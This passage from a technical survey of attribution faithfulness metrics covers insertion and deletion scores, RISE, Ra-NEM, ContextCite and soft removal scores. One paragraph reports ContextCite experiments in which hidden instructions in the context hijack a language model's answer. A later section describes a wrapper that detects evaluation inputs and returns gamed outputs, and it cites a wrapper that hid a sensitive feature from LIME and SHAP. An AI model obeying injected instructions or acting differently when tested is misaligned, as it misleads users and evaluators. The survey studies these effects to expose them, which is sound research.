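and lower is better. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, the mask network scored 0.318, the best of the other methods 0.415, and boxes drawn by people 0.284.

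Dabkowski and Gal describe the metric as almost a direct translation of the search for the smallest sufficient region. Their training objective rewards the same two things as the metric, a small area and a high probability for the class. But training never used cropping, so the metric's removal rule was new to the mask network. Cropping also favours compact masks, since one stray pixel in a corner can stretch the cropped rectangle across the picture.

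### RISE and the scores published with it

RISE avoids optimisation. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of pixel $u$ as the average output over random masks that keep it, and estimate this from $N$ masks:

$$S(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M) \mid M(u)=1\big] \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(u)$$

Here $x \odot M$ multiplies each pixel by its mask value, so removed pixels turn black. In the three-word model, A and B each score 0.85 and C scores 0.75, which gives the same order as SHAP.

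Each mask starts as a random 7-by-7 grid, which RISE enlarges smoothly and shifts at random. The coarse grid reduces the number of possible masks and, like the smoothness terms of 2017, avoids adversarial effects from fine patterns. RISE used 8,000 masks per image for ResNet-50 and 4,000 for the older convolutional network VGG16.

The paper that introduced RISE also introduced the insertion and deletion scores, and RISE came first on both for both networks:

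| Method | ResNet-50, deletion (lower is better) | ResNet-50, insertion (higher is better) | VGG16, deletion | VGG16, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | **0.108** | **0.727** | **0.098** | **0.666** |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion with a sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

RISE and LIME, which both remove random combinations of regions, took the first two places in every column. Occlusion, which removes one region at a time, came last. The removal rule can't explain all of RISE's lead, because RISE also came first on insertion, which starts from a blurred image, while RISE's masks use black. In a test of whether the heatmap's highest point falls on the object, RISE came first for VGG16 on both datasets but only third for ResNet-50.

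### Fixing the area of the mask

The objective of 2017 adds a probability, an area and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and nothing says which mask is right. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore fix the area and optimise only the output:

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \lVert m \rVert_1 = a|\Omega|} f_c(\Phi(x, m))$$

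Here $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels, $a$ is the fraction to keep and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of sufficiently smooth masks. To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask values and penalises their distance from a list with the right number of zeros and ones. Repeating the procedure for several areas shows how much of the picture the network needs. The extremal perturbation is the smallest mask that reaches a chosen output, such as the output on the full image.

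VGG16's class score for a photograph of a porcupine was higher when the optimised mask kept only 15 percent of the image than when the whole image was used. The mask can thus increase the evidence for a class as well as preserve it.

For a given area, this objective is the height of an insertion curve at one point, with blur as the removal rule. But the mask for each area is optimized separately, while an attribution has to put all pixels in one order that works at every point on the curve.

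### How Ra-NEM trains on the whole curve

Ra-NEM (Ranking Neural Explanation Mask) trains a network to produce that order. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel introduced it in October 2026 in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. The classifier stays unchanged, and a smaller explainer network takes the classifier's internal activations as input and scores every pixel.

The insertion area is the average output over all $d$ steps of the curve:

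$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f_c\big(\omega(x, \text{top}_k(a))\big)$$

$a$ is now the attribution, $\text{top}_k(a)$ contains its $k$ highest-ranked pixels, and $\omega$ fills in the rest by the removal rule. For an image with 50,176 pixels, the full sum would need one classifier evaluation per pixel. Møller and colleagues instead pick $k$ at random. The output at a random $k$ equals the area on average, so training the attribution on that output also trains it on the area.

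They use six values of $k$ per image, one from each sixth of the range. Their theoretical bound is weak for so few samples. With six random values and outputs between 0 and 1, it allows an error above 0.5 with a probability of up to about 10 percent. Errors on single images matter less in training, which averages over thousands of images.

The next difficulty is that a small change in the scores usually leaves the top $k$ pixels the same, so the gradient is zero. Ra-NEM first adds random noise to each score,

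$$g_i = -\log(-\log u_i), \qquad u_i \text{ uniform between 0 and 1},$$

and then selects the $k$ largest values of $a_i + g_i$. This is the Gumbel top-$k$ trick, named after the distribution of the noise. The result is the same as drawing $k$ pixels one after another without replacement, where each remaining pixel has a chance proportional to $e^{a_i}$. Suppose that A, B and C have weights $e^{a_i}$ of 2, 1 and 1. A is then the first choice half the time, and it is among the top two with a probability of 5/6. The noise lets training try pixels just below the cut-off, and one sort is enough for any $k$.

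The noise alone doesn't provide a gradient. For this, Ra-NEM uses a mask of exact zeros and ones when it runs the classifier, but computes the gradient as if the mask changed smoothly around the $k$-th score. The loss for one draw is

$$\ell(a \mid x, g, k) = -f_c\big(\omega(x, \text{top}_k(a+g))\big),$$

where $c$ is the class that the classifier predicts for the full image. The loss has no weights for size or smoothness, because $k$ sets the size. For each draw, the training procedure fills the gaps with zeros, blur or noise at random.

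This loss does not measure the usual deletion curve, which removes the highest-ranked pixels first. Møller and colleagues argue that it covers deletion as well as insertion, but the deletion curve in their formula removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, which Gevaert and colleagues showed only retraces the insertion curve. In the three-word model, the order that maximises the output of the kept words is A, C, B, which has the worst comprehensiveness of any order. Testing the removed part too would take two model evaluations per mask instead of one, as *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes for a similar choice.

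The published results nevertheless appear to use the usual deletion curve. They give RISE a combined score of 0.568 on ResNet-50, close to the 0.619 calculated from the numbers in RISE's own paper. If they do use that curve, part of the evaluation measures something that Ra-NEM did not directly optimise.

### First on three models, fifth on the fourth

The main score is the area under the insertion curve, starting from a blurred image, minus the area under the deletion curve, with deleted pixels set to zero. It was measured on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and the explainers were trained on 10,000 others. The extremal masks in this test had a fixed area of 10 percent of the image. NEMt is an earlier mask network from the same research group. IBA limits how much information each region can pass to the classifier. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network.

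| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | **0.607** | **0.468** | 0.395 | **0.506** | **0.494** |
| IBA | 0.531 | 0.311 | 0.522 | – | 0.455 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | **0.532** | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 | 0.390 |
| Extremal masks | 0.436 | 0.251 | 0.474 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
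| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |
| Gradient | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 | 0.294 |

Ra-NEM has the best average score and takes about 0.004 seconds per explanation, compared with 12.8 for RISE. Its lead is less secure on individual models. Møller and colleagues report highly significant differences except against the runner-up on ResNet-50 (RISE) and on the ViT (integrated gradients). When they retrained Ra-NEM five times for ResNet-50, it scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the 0.607 in the main results. They state a lead of 0.095 over NEMt on ConvNeXt, but by their own figures it is 0.028.

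Another comparison contains an apparent error. Møller and colleagues test whether FORgrad, a filter that removes high-frequency noise from gradients, brings gradient methods up to Ra-NEM's level on ResNet-50. They compare Ra-NEM's ResNet-50 value of 0.607 with 0.374 for integrated gradients, 0.343 for GradSHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP) and 0.294 for the plain gradient, but these last three values are averages over four models. The ResNet-50 values are 0.397, 0.389 and 0.396.

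The filtered scores, the highest of which is 0.407, are probably averages too, because otherwise the filter would have made the plain gradient much worse. If so, the fair comparison is with Ra-NEM's average of 0.494, and Ra-NEM would still lead, but by 0.087 instead of 0.200.

Earlier methods had optimised the insertion or deletion curve directly, although Møller and colleagues write that they know of none. *Learn to Rank* trained a network on differentiable versions of both scores six months before Ra-NEM, and it cites earlier work that used them for optimisation. TRACE searched for the best order in 2024, and beam search did so for the equivalent text scores in 2022. Ra-NEM's narrower contribution is a low-compute way to estimate the gradient from random values of $k$.

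### No removal rule is held out

A method that trains on a removal score could learn the peculiarities of the removal rule. The obvious check is to score it under a rule that training never used. Møller and colleagues do vary the rule on ConvNeXt, but only among the three used in training:

| Method | Noise | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | **0.429** | **0.466** | **0.261** |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
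| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

They conclude that the ranking appears stable, but the order of integrated gradients and RISE depends on the set-up. RISE is ahead under every rule here, whereas integrated gradients beat RISE by 0.332 to 0.253 in the main test, which combines insertion from blur with deletion by zeros on the same network.

A further test measures how much of the image must be removed before the predicted class changes. Ra-NEM had to remove 16.8 percent on ResNet-50 and 21.2 percent on ConvNeXt, compared with 24.2 and 43.8 percent for RISE. The test again followed training by setting removed pixels to zero.

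Møller and colleagues come closest to testing a held-out rule in an experiment they present as a check on training settings. They trained one version of Ra-NEM for ConvNeXt with noise only. It reached 0.465 on the usual score, which uses blur and zeros, almost the same as the 0.468 of the version trained on all three rules. This is good evidence that Ra-NEM doesn't depend on training with the exact replacement used for scoring, although it comes from one network and apparently one training run.

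A stronger check would use a different kind of replacement, such as pixels from another photograph, or attention masking in the ViT. *Back to the Baseline* found that the choice of replacement rule affected insertion scores more for a ViT than for ResNet-50, and suggested the architecture and the training images as possible causes. Results for one type of network may therefore not hold for another. Even a good result under a rule not used in training would show only that the ranking predicts the effects of removal more generally.

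The fine detail in Ra-NEM's heatmaps makes such a check important. For a hammer, Ra-NEM highlights the shaft and the outline of the head, and Møller and colleagues infer that the classifier doesn't need most of the head. They consider the smoothness of other methods' heatmaps a bias. But Fong and Vedaldi added smoothness because detailed masks can exploit artefacts, and Ra-NEM has no smoothness term. Its binary masks can't dim pixels slightly, and the random noise and shared explainer make exact patterns harder to rely on. It is unknown whether these safeguards are sufficient.

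### The parameter randomisation test

One of Ra-NEM's other tests removes nothing from the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replace a trained model's weights with random ones and explain the same image again. They randomise the layers one at a time or cumulatively, starting from the output. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't depend on what the model has learned.

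Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values while propagating backward, failed this test. Its heatmaps stayed nearly the same as random values replaced the network's learned weights, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed.

The result can depend on the similarity measure. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised. The rank correlation stayed high for absolute scores but fell to zero almost immediately for signed scores. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a correlation near zero for integrated gradients once the last layer was random.

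A method that fails the test is unsuitable for debugging a model, but passing shows much less, since a heatmap of fresh random noise would also pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the data and the task. On tasks designed to control for this, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed.

Ra-NEM's average rank correlation was 0.051, which Møller and colleagues count as a pass. The values for the four models were 0.091, −0.096, 0.182 and 0.029, so the negative one partly cancels the others in the average. All four are fairly small, and the largest is for VGG16.

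Randomising the classifier doesn't show that Ra-NEM's attributions depend on how the model works or rule out that the explainer has taken a shortcut, such as outlining the object in the picture, although Møller and colleagues conclude that it does both. The explainer takes the classifier's activations as input, so randomising the classifier scrambles that input. An explainer that had learned to outline objects from those activations would also produce a different heatmap. Møller and colleagues themselves call the result unsurprising for this reason.

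Randomising only the final classification layer would be more informative. If the explainer reads only earlier layers, its heatmap would stay the same unless the explainer was retrained, even though the predictions had become meaningless. Extremal masks don't have this problem, because the method optimises a new mask for the randomised network. Fong and colleagues found that their masks changed considerably after randomisation.

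Ra-NEM's heatmaps also changed least on average when a little noise was added to the image. A heatmap that never changes would do best on this measure but fail the randomisation test, so together the two tests rule out some trivial explanations, although an explainer that outlines objects could still pass both.

### The case for training on the score

Møller and colleagues defend optimising the insertion and deletion curves as a principled way to produce attributions, if one accepts that the curves measure faithfulness. The paper's title states this condition. They add that researchers widely use these curves to judge whether an attribution captures how a model works.

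They acknowledge the criticism that removal scores depend on the replacement, the number of steps and the order of removal. In response, they evaluate with both curves and two replacements, train with three replacements, and draw $k$ at random so that the explainer can't adapt to a fixed number of steps. They take Ra-NEM's robustness as a sign that the results generalise. These measures reduce dependence on any one setting, and the noise-only experiment supports them. But adding the test's replacements to the training also makes training more like the test, and the swirls on the cup came from a mask optimised under three rules.

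Another argument is that many methods already look for a small region that preserves the prediction, but have to choose a weight for its size. Optimising the whole insertion curve removes this choice, because the best possible curve gives the highest output at every size. This is an advantage over the 2017 objective, where $\lambda_1$ has to be tuned again when the classifier changes.

One ranking can be optimal at every size only if the best set of $k$ pixels always contains the best smaller sets. Møller and colleagues assume this property in their proof and call it monotonicity, but concede that it is arguably unrealistic for many models. They argue that training still finds a useful compromise without it, and that anyone who presents a single heatmap implicitly assumes it too. Fong and colleagues found that a larger optimal mask gave at least as high an output as a smaller one for 98.45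 percent of ImageNet images, up to the area that matched the output on the full image. That result compares only outputs, and the larger mask need not contain the smaller one.

They also concede that the comparison may be unfair to NEMt and the extremal masks, which select a set of pixels and were not designed to rank every pixel. A limitation of Ra-NEM is that only the order of its scores has meaning.

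Ra-NEM learns from other photographs and then predicts an explanation for the test image, which it can't adjust to that image. Møller and colleagues suggest this is the main reason it doesn't always score best. Its results are also harder to dismiss than those of a search on each image, because the explainer must have learned regularities that hold for new photographs. These could be in how the classifier recognises objects or in how it responds to missing pixels, and the removal scores reward both.

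## Attributing language model answers to their context

Attribution is also used with language models that answer questions from documents in the prompt. A reader may want to know which passage a sentence in the answer came from. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this context attribution in *ContextCite*. The features, which they call sources, are usually whole sentences, and the output is the probability the model gives to the answer it has already written.

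Context attribution methods look for the sources that caused a model to write a statement, whether or not those sources support it. If a model misreads a passage and writes something false as a result, that passage should score high even though no passage supports the statement.

### A linear model of random removals

ContextCite is a close relative of LIME. For one answer, it works as follows:

1. Keep each source with probability one half and delete the others from the prompt. Record the choice as a vector $v$, with $v_i = 1$ if source $i$ stays.
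2. Compute the probability $f(v)$ that the model gives to the original answer with this shortened context.
3. Convert it to log-odds, $y = \log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$, which suit a linear model better because they have no upper or lower limit.
4. Repeat this $n$ times and fit a linear model with a penalty on the size of its weights:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j - b - w\cdot v_j\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

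The weight $w_i$ is the attribution of source $i$. The LASSO penalty sets most weights to zero. This is appropriate because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it keeps the number of model runs needed small. In one example, 32 random subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Unlike LIME, ContextCite weights all subsets equally, so its scores describe the average effect of a sentence when about half of the other sentences are missing.

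### Two tests, both based on removal

The first test deletes the $k$ highest-scoring sources and measures how far the log-probability of the answer $R$ falls, given the context $C$ and the query $Q$:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \text{ without the top } k, Q)$$

This is comprehensiveness at a single cut, with deletion as the removal rule.

The second test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), draws fresh random subsets $v_1, \dots, v_m$. It adds up the attributions $\tau_i$ of the sources in each subset and computes the rank correlation $\rho$ between these sums and the actual probabilities:

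$$\text{LDS} = \rho\big(\{f(v_1), \dots, f(v_m)\},\; \{\tau\cdot v_1, \dots, \tau\cdot v_m\}\big)$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA asks questions about a Wikipedia article (166 sentences on average), Hotpot QA requires facts from several documents (42 sentences), and CNN DailyMail asks for summaries of news articles (32 sentences). With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and semantic similarity on both tests. At $k = 1$, it could at best tie with leave-one-out, as in the earlier tests that deleted one word.

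The paper presents these scores in charts. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) later measured ContextCite's LDS for Llama-3-8B on the same datasets and obtained 0.97, 0.87 and 0.94. The correlation was lower when Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words as sources, possibly because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

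### What fresh removals can test

The LDS looks less circular than the top-$k$ drop because it uses removals that were not used to fit ContextCite. Testing on held-out data is the standard check on any regression, since a linear model with over a hundred weights could fit 32 subsets perfectly and still fail to predict the effects of other removals. A correlation of 0.97 is good evidence that ContextCite predicts the effects of removing sentences.

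The test still resembles the method because the fresh subsets come from the same distribution as the training subsets. ContextCite therefore trains and tests on contexts with about half their sentences missing. Leave-one-out measures single deletions from the full context, which puts it at a disadvantage on this test, much as each of the older text methods did worse under a removal rule other than its own.

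The larger limitation would remain even with a different distribution. Held-out data shows whether the regression predicts the effect of removal. Training and testing both rely on the assumption that this effect is the right measure of a source's importance.

One ContextCite experiment has a ground truth that doesn't come from removal scores. The researchers hid instructions in the context that hijacked the model's answer, then checked whether ContextCite ranked the hidden text first. It did so for 90 percent of the handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85 percent of the optimised ones, and 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. The paper's main text claims over 95 percent for both kinds of attack, which the Phi-3-mini figures contradict. The result is useful for security, but the test favours removal, because a successful attack changes the answer and the rest of the context seldom repeats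 the hidden instructions.

### Two passages that state the same fact

Repetition is where removal effects and importance come apart. Suppose two passages both state the fact that answers the question, and the model gives the answer a probability of 0.95 if at least one is present and 0.05 if neither is. Ignoring the penalty and weighting all four combinations equally, the linear fit gives each passage a weight of 2.94:

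| Passages kept | Both | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual log-odds | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 | −2.94 |
| Log-odds from the linear model | 4.42 | 1.47 | 1.47 | −1.47 |

Leave-one-out scores both passages 0, as it did with the redundant words A and B. ContextCite gives them equal credit, which seems more sensible. Its LDS is about 0.82 over many fresh removals.

Two different models could produce this table. One copies the fact from the first passage and uses the second only if the first is missing, so with the full context its answer comes from the first passage alone. The other combines both passages whenever they are present. Both models respond identically to every possible removal, so ContextCite gives them the same attributions, and neither the LDS nor the top-$k$ drop can show that these attributions describe one model better than the other. Whether the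 answer came from one passage or both would matter to a reader if the first passage came from an official record and the second from an anonymous forum.

It would not matter to someone who only wants to delete whatever makes the model give this answer, although they couldn't tell from the weights alone that they need to delete both passages.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest that users hold out a few removals and check the LDS before trusting an attribution. In the two-passage case, this check would probably not reveal the problem, since an LDS of 0.82 is respectable. With ten copies of the fact, a random subset has a 1 in 1,024 chance of omitting all of them. There is therefore a 97 percent chance that every one of the 32 training subsets includes at least one copy, in which case ContextCite finds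 no effect for any copy. A handful of held-out subsets would almost certainly all include a copy too, so the check would also miss the effect.

Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of those that remain. Their example is "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If the second sentence is deleted, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie.

### Facts the model already knows

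A passage may score close to zero if it states a fact the model already learned in training, because the model can still use that knowledge when the passage is removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept the low score as unintuitive but correct, since the model did not need the passage. Trinh and colleagues regard it as a failure, because someone checking the answer might discard the passage that supports it.

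Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts and compared how each method ranked the same passages before and after. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. They argue that a faithful method should give a stable ranking. This is reasonable if the scores are meant to show which passages support an answer, but too strict if they are meant to show what caused it. Fine-tuning may have changed which passages the model relies on, and a faithful attribution would then have to change too.

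Their comparison also shows how the score affects the choice of method. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out cheaply, TracLLM combines a search with scores similar to leave-one-out, and TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with a nearest-neighbour lookup. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, where higher is better in every column:

| Method | Top-1 drop, TyDi QA | LDS, TyDi QA | Accuracy-based score, cybersecurity |
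|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 61.66 | **0.96** | 0.33 |
| AttriBoT | **99.75** | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| TracLLM | 50.23 | 0.76 | **0.62** |
| TokenShapley | 49.81 | 0.56 | 0.30 |

Trinh and colleagues note that the top-1 drop is close to what leave-one-out methods measure and the LDS close to what ContextCite fits. ContextCite had the highest LDS for all three models on all three main datasets. AttriBoT had the largest top-1 drop in six of the nine cases, and ContextCite had a larger one in the other three, all with Llama-3-8B. No method can have a larger top-1 drop than exact leave-one-out, so AttriBoT's approximation must have been poor in those three cases, unless the implementations differed in what they removed or measured.

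Their proposed complement, the accuracy-based score, is the geometric mean of two shares of the accuracy that the context adds: the share that the top passages recover on their own, and the share that is lost when they are removed. It replaces the probability of one answer with accuracy on a task, which may be closer to what users care about, but it still relies on removing passages and observing the output. The accuracy-based results also come from a different dataset, so the score may not be the reason a different method wins. For Llama-3-8B, the shares for three of the four methods are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that they rest on small or coarsely rounded differences in accuracy.

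### How later methods were scored

Most later methods have kept removal as the standard. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which predicts the effects of removal from attention weights, so attributing a new answer requires no removals. AT2 learns a coefficient for each attention head, one of the many units that move information between tokens. A source's score is the sum of the attention it receives across heads, weighted by these coefficients. Training uses 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, or about 64,000 model runs.

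For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 did about as well on the top-5 drop and the LDS as a ContextCite-style fit with many removals per example. The researchers state that they use removals as ground truth for both training and evaluation. They also tested whether AT2 could help improve answers on Hotpot QA by keeping only the passages it ranked highest and having the model answer again. The answers improved more than when a ContextCite-style fit on 32 removals ranked the passages. This improvement is useful regardless of how well the scores explain the first answer.

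*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses earlier results to decide which removals to try next. It compares methods using the same number of model calls for each. In one comparison, deleting the top three segments lowered the average log-likelihood by 0.917 for the new method, 0.879 for SHAP, 0.802 for ContextCite and 0.107 for random choices. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found the opposite order for ContextCite and a version of SHAP, so the ranking depends on the set-up even when the score is the same. A second score compares the meaning of the original answer with the meaning of a new answer generated after the removal.

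Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, avoid the question of faithfulness by defining their target as the leave-one-out values themselves. Computing these exactly takes one run per token. Their algorithm takes the first-order effect of weakening each token from an exact gradient, estimates the higher-order effects from random directions, and tests individually the tokens whose estimates are least certain. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of

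$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

evaluations, however long the prompt is. The guarantee assumes that the higher-order effects shrink quickly, and experiments on Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this. Since the claim is only that the estimates are close to the leave-one-out values, comparing them with those values is a fair test. For the two passages above, though, a perfect estimate would be 0 and 0.

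### Soft removal and the amount of text that survives

The scores so far are computed by deleting a fixed selection of sources. *Soft* scores, which Zhao and Shan proposed for language models in 2024, use each token's attribution as a probability. If token $i$ has an attribution $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the sufficiency test keeps its embedding, the vector that represents it, with probability $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. The comprehensiveness test keeps the embedding with probability $1 - s_i$.

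Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the model's predictions for the next token before and after this change, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when all embeddings are zero. The two scores are

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\, \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0},$$

and higher is better for both. The purpose was to use the whole attribution and avoid the unnatural inputs that hard deletion creates. By this formula, however, each token is still either intact or blank, and only the selection is random.

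*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, by Huang and Chan, identifies a bias in these scores. A method that gives words larger attribution scores on average keeps more words in the sufficiency test and removes more in the comprehensiveness test, so it does better on both even if it ranks the words no better. Suppose one method gives three words attribution scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. Both rank the words in the same order, but in the sufficiency test the first keeps 1.8 words on average and the second keeps 1.26.

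The remedy raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the expected share of kept words equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For $\pi = 0.5$, the first method needs $\alpha \approx 1.47$ and the second needs half that, and both end up with 0.86, 0.47 and 0.17. The test repeats this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the curve. A score of zero stays zero at any positive power, so a method that gives many words a score of zero cannot reach the higher targets.

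The control changed the rankings considerably, as the table shows for film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, and Value Zeroing blanks one token at a time inside the network. The original and controlled values are on different scales, so only the order within a column is meaningful.

| Method | Words kept | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, controlled | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, controlled |
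|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | **0.138** | 0.590 | **0.013** | **0.437** |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 | 0.005 | 0.412 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 | 0.005 | 0.410 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 | 0.006 | 0.399 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 | 0.006 | 0.402 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | **0.603** | 0.004 | 0.433 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 | 0.004 | 0.420 |

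After the correction, random scores fall from second place to last on sufficiency, and attention rises from second-to-last place to first. This is an improvement, because a metric that ranks random scores second is defective. On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat all three gradient methods. Huang and Chan also observe that the methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ is above about one half. They leave open whether this is because the model needs the surrounding words or because the methods rank the top words in the wrong order.

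The evidence for Grad-ELLM itself is weaker. It has the best average soft comprehensiveness over five datasets, 0.919 against 0.887 for the runner-up, but this measure can exceed 1, and values on one dataset, BoolQ, reach 2.4. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM drops to fourth, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of network layers Grad-ELLM combines. For each dataset and model, they tried up to five settings and kept the one that scored best on these same measures, while most of the other methods ran with default settings.

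The removal rule affects the rankings here too. When the researchers froze the attention weights at their values for the full text, so that blanking a token could not redirect attention, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh of nine on average comprehensiveness for Llama, and Value Zeroing came first. Equalising the number of remaining words makes the comparison fairer under a given rule, but it does not settle which rule to use. Huang and Chan concede that inputs with blanked embeddings may still differ from natural text, a problem that other researchers address by training the model on masked inputs.

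## Near-perfect scores with unchanged explanations

Training shapes a text classifier's outputs on complete texts but does not directly constrain its outputs on a review with every tenth word missing. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every complete review and disagree on the incomplete ones. Because removal scores depend heavily on the outputs for incomplete reviews, they can differ greatly between two models that behave identically in normal use.

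In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues raised models' comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores close to their limits without changing the models' predictions on complete texts or the words highlighted as the explanation.

### A wrapper that detects the test

The method puts a wrapper around an existing classifier. The wrapper contains a second model, the case detector, which classifies its input as a complete text, only the highlighted words, or the text without them. For the last two types of input, it also predicts which class the classifier assigned to the complete text. The detector therefore distinguishes five cases when there are two classes, and $2K + 1$ cases when there are $K$ classes.

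Hsia and colleagues trained the detector on every training text and its two partial versions, each labelled with its case. The detector and the classifier were both BERT models, and the explanation was the top 10 percent of tokens. Each combination of classifier and attribution method needed its own detector.

The wrapper then follows three rules:

- For a complete text, it returns the classifier's own output.
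- For the highlighted words of a text predicted as class $y$, it gives $y$ a probability of 1.
- For the remaining words of such a text, it gives $y$ a probability of 0 and another class a probability of 1.

Let $c$ be the classifier's probability for the predicted class on the complete text $x$, and let $e$ be the highlighted words. The paper reverses the usual sign of sufficiency, so higher is better for both scores:

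$$\text{comprehensiveness} = c - f(x \setminus e), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(e) - c$$

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Comprehensiveness is therefore at most $c$, which it reaches when the remaining words get a probability of 0, and sufficiency is at most $1 - c$, which it reaches when the highlighted words get a probability of 1. In the sum, $c$ cancels:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} + \text{sufficiency} = f(e) - f(x \setminus e) \le 1$$

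This sum is Zhou and Shah's $\Delta$ at a single cut. It contains only outputs on partial texts, so the classifier's behaviour on the complete text affects it only by determining which class to measure.

The three-word model outputs 0.9 for the complete text. Highlighting A gives a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and a sufficiency of 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. Highlighting C gives 0.1 and −0.6. With a perfect detector, the wrapper raises comprehensiveness to 0.9 and sufficiency to 0.1 for both highlights, the highest possible values. The scores no longer depend on which words the explanation selects.

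### Random highlights overtake LIME

On film reviews, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances the classes, was 92.4 with and without the wrapper. The removal scores changed as follows:

| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
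| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

With the wrapper, random highlights score 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME on the original classifier. The paper prints exactly the same numbers for random highlights on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. The conclusion holds without that row, because on MultiRC, which asks questions about paragraphs, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of random highlights from 0.10 to 0.75, while LIME scored 0.31 on the original classifier.

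The effect on sufficiency is weaker for film reviews. The paper reports an average gain of 0.05 across four rows, but nearly all of it comes from the doubtful random row. The paper also states that the wrapper's confidence on the highlighted words was 100 percent, which would make a negative sufficiency impossible. Detector errors may explain part of the shortfall, since the detector identified the right case for 85 to 94 percent of the film review inputs. On BoolQ, where the detector for LIME was 99.8 percent accurate, the two scores added up to the maximum of 1.00.

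The explanations stay the same if the highlights come from the original classifier. But LIME queries the model with words missing, so running it on the wrapped model could trigger the detector and produce different highlights. Hsia and colleagues mention earlier research in which Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness with a wrapper that hid a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP.

### What follows for models that nobody has altered

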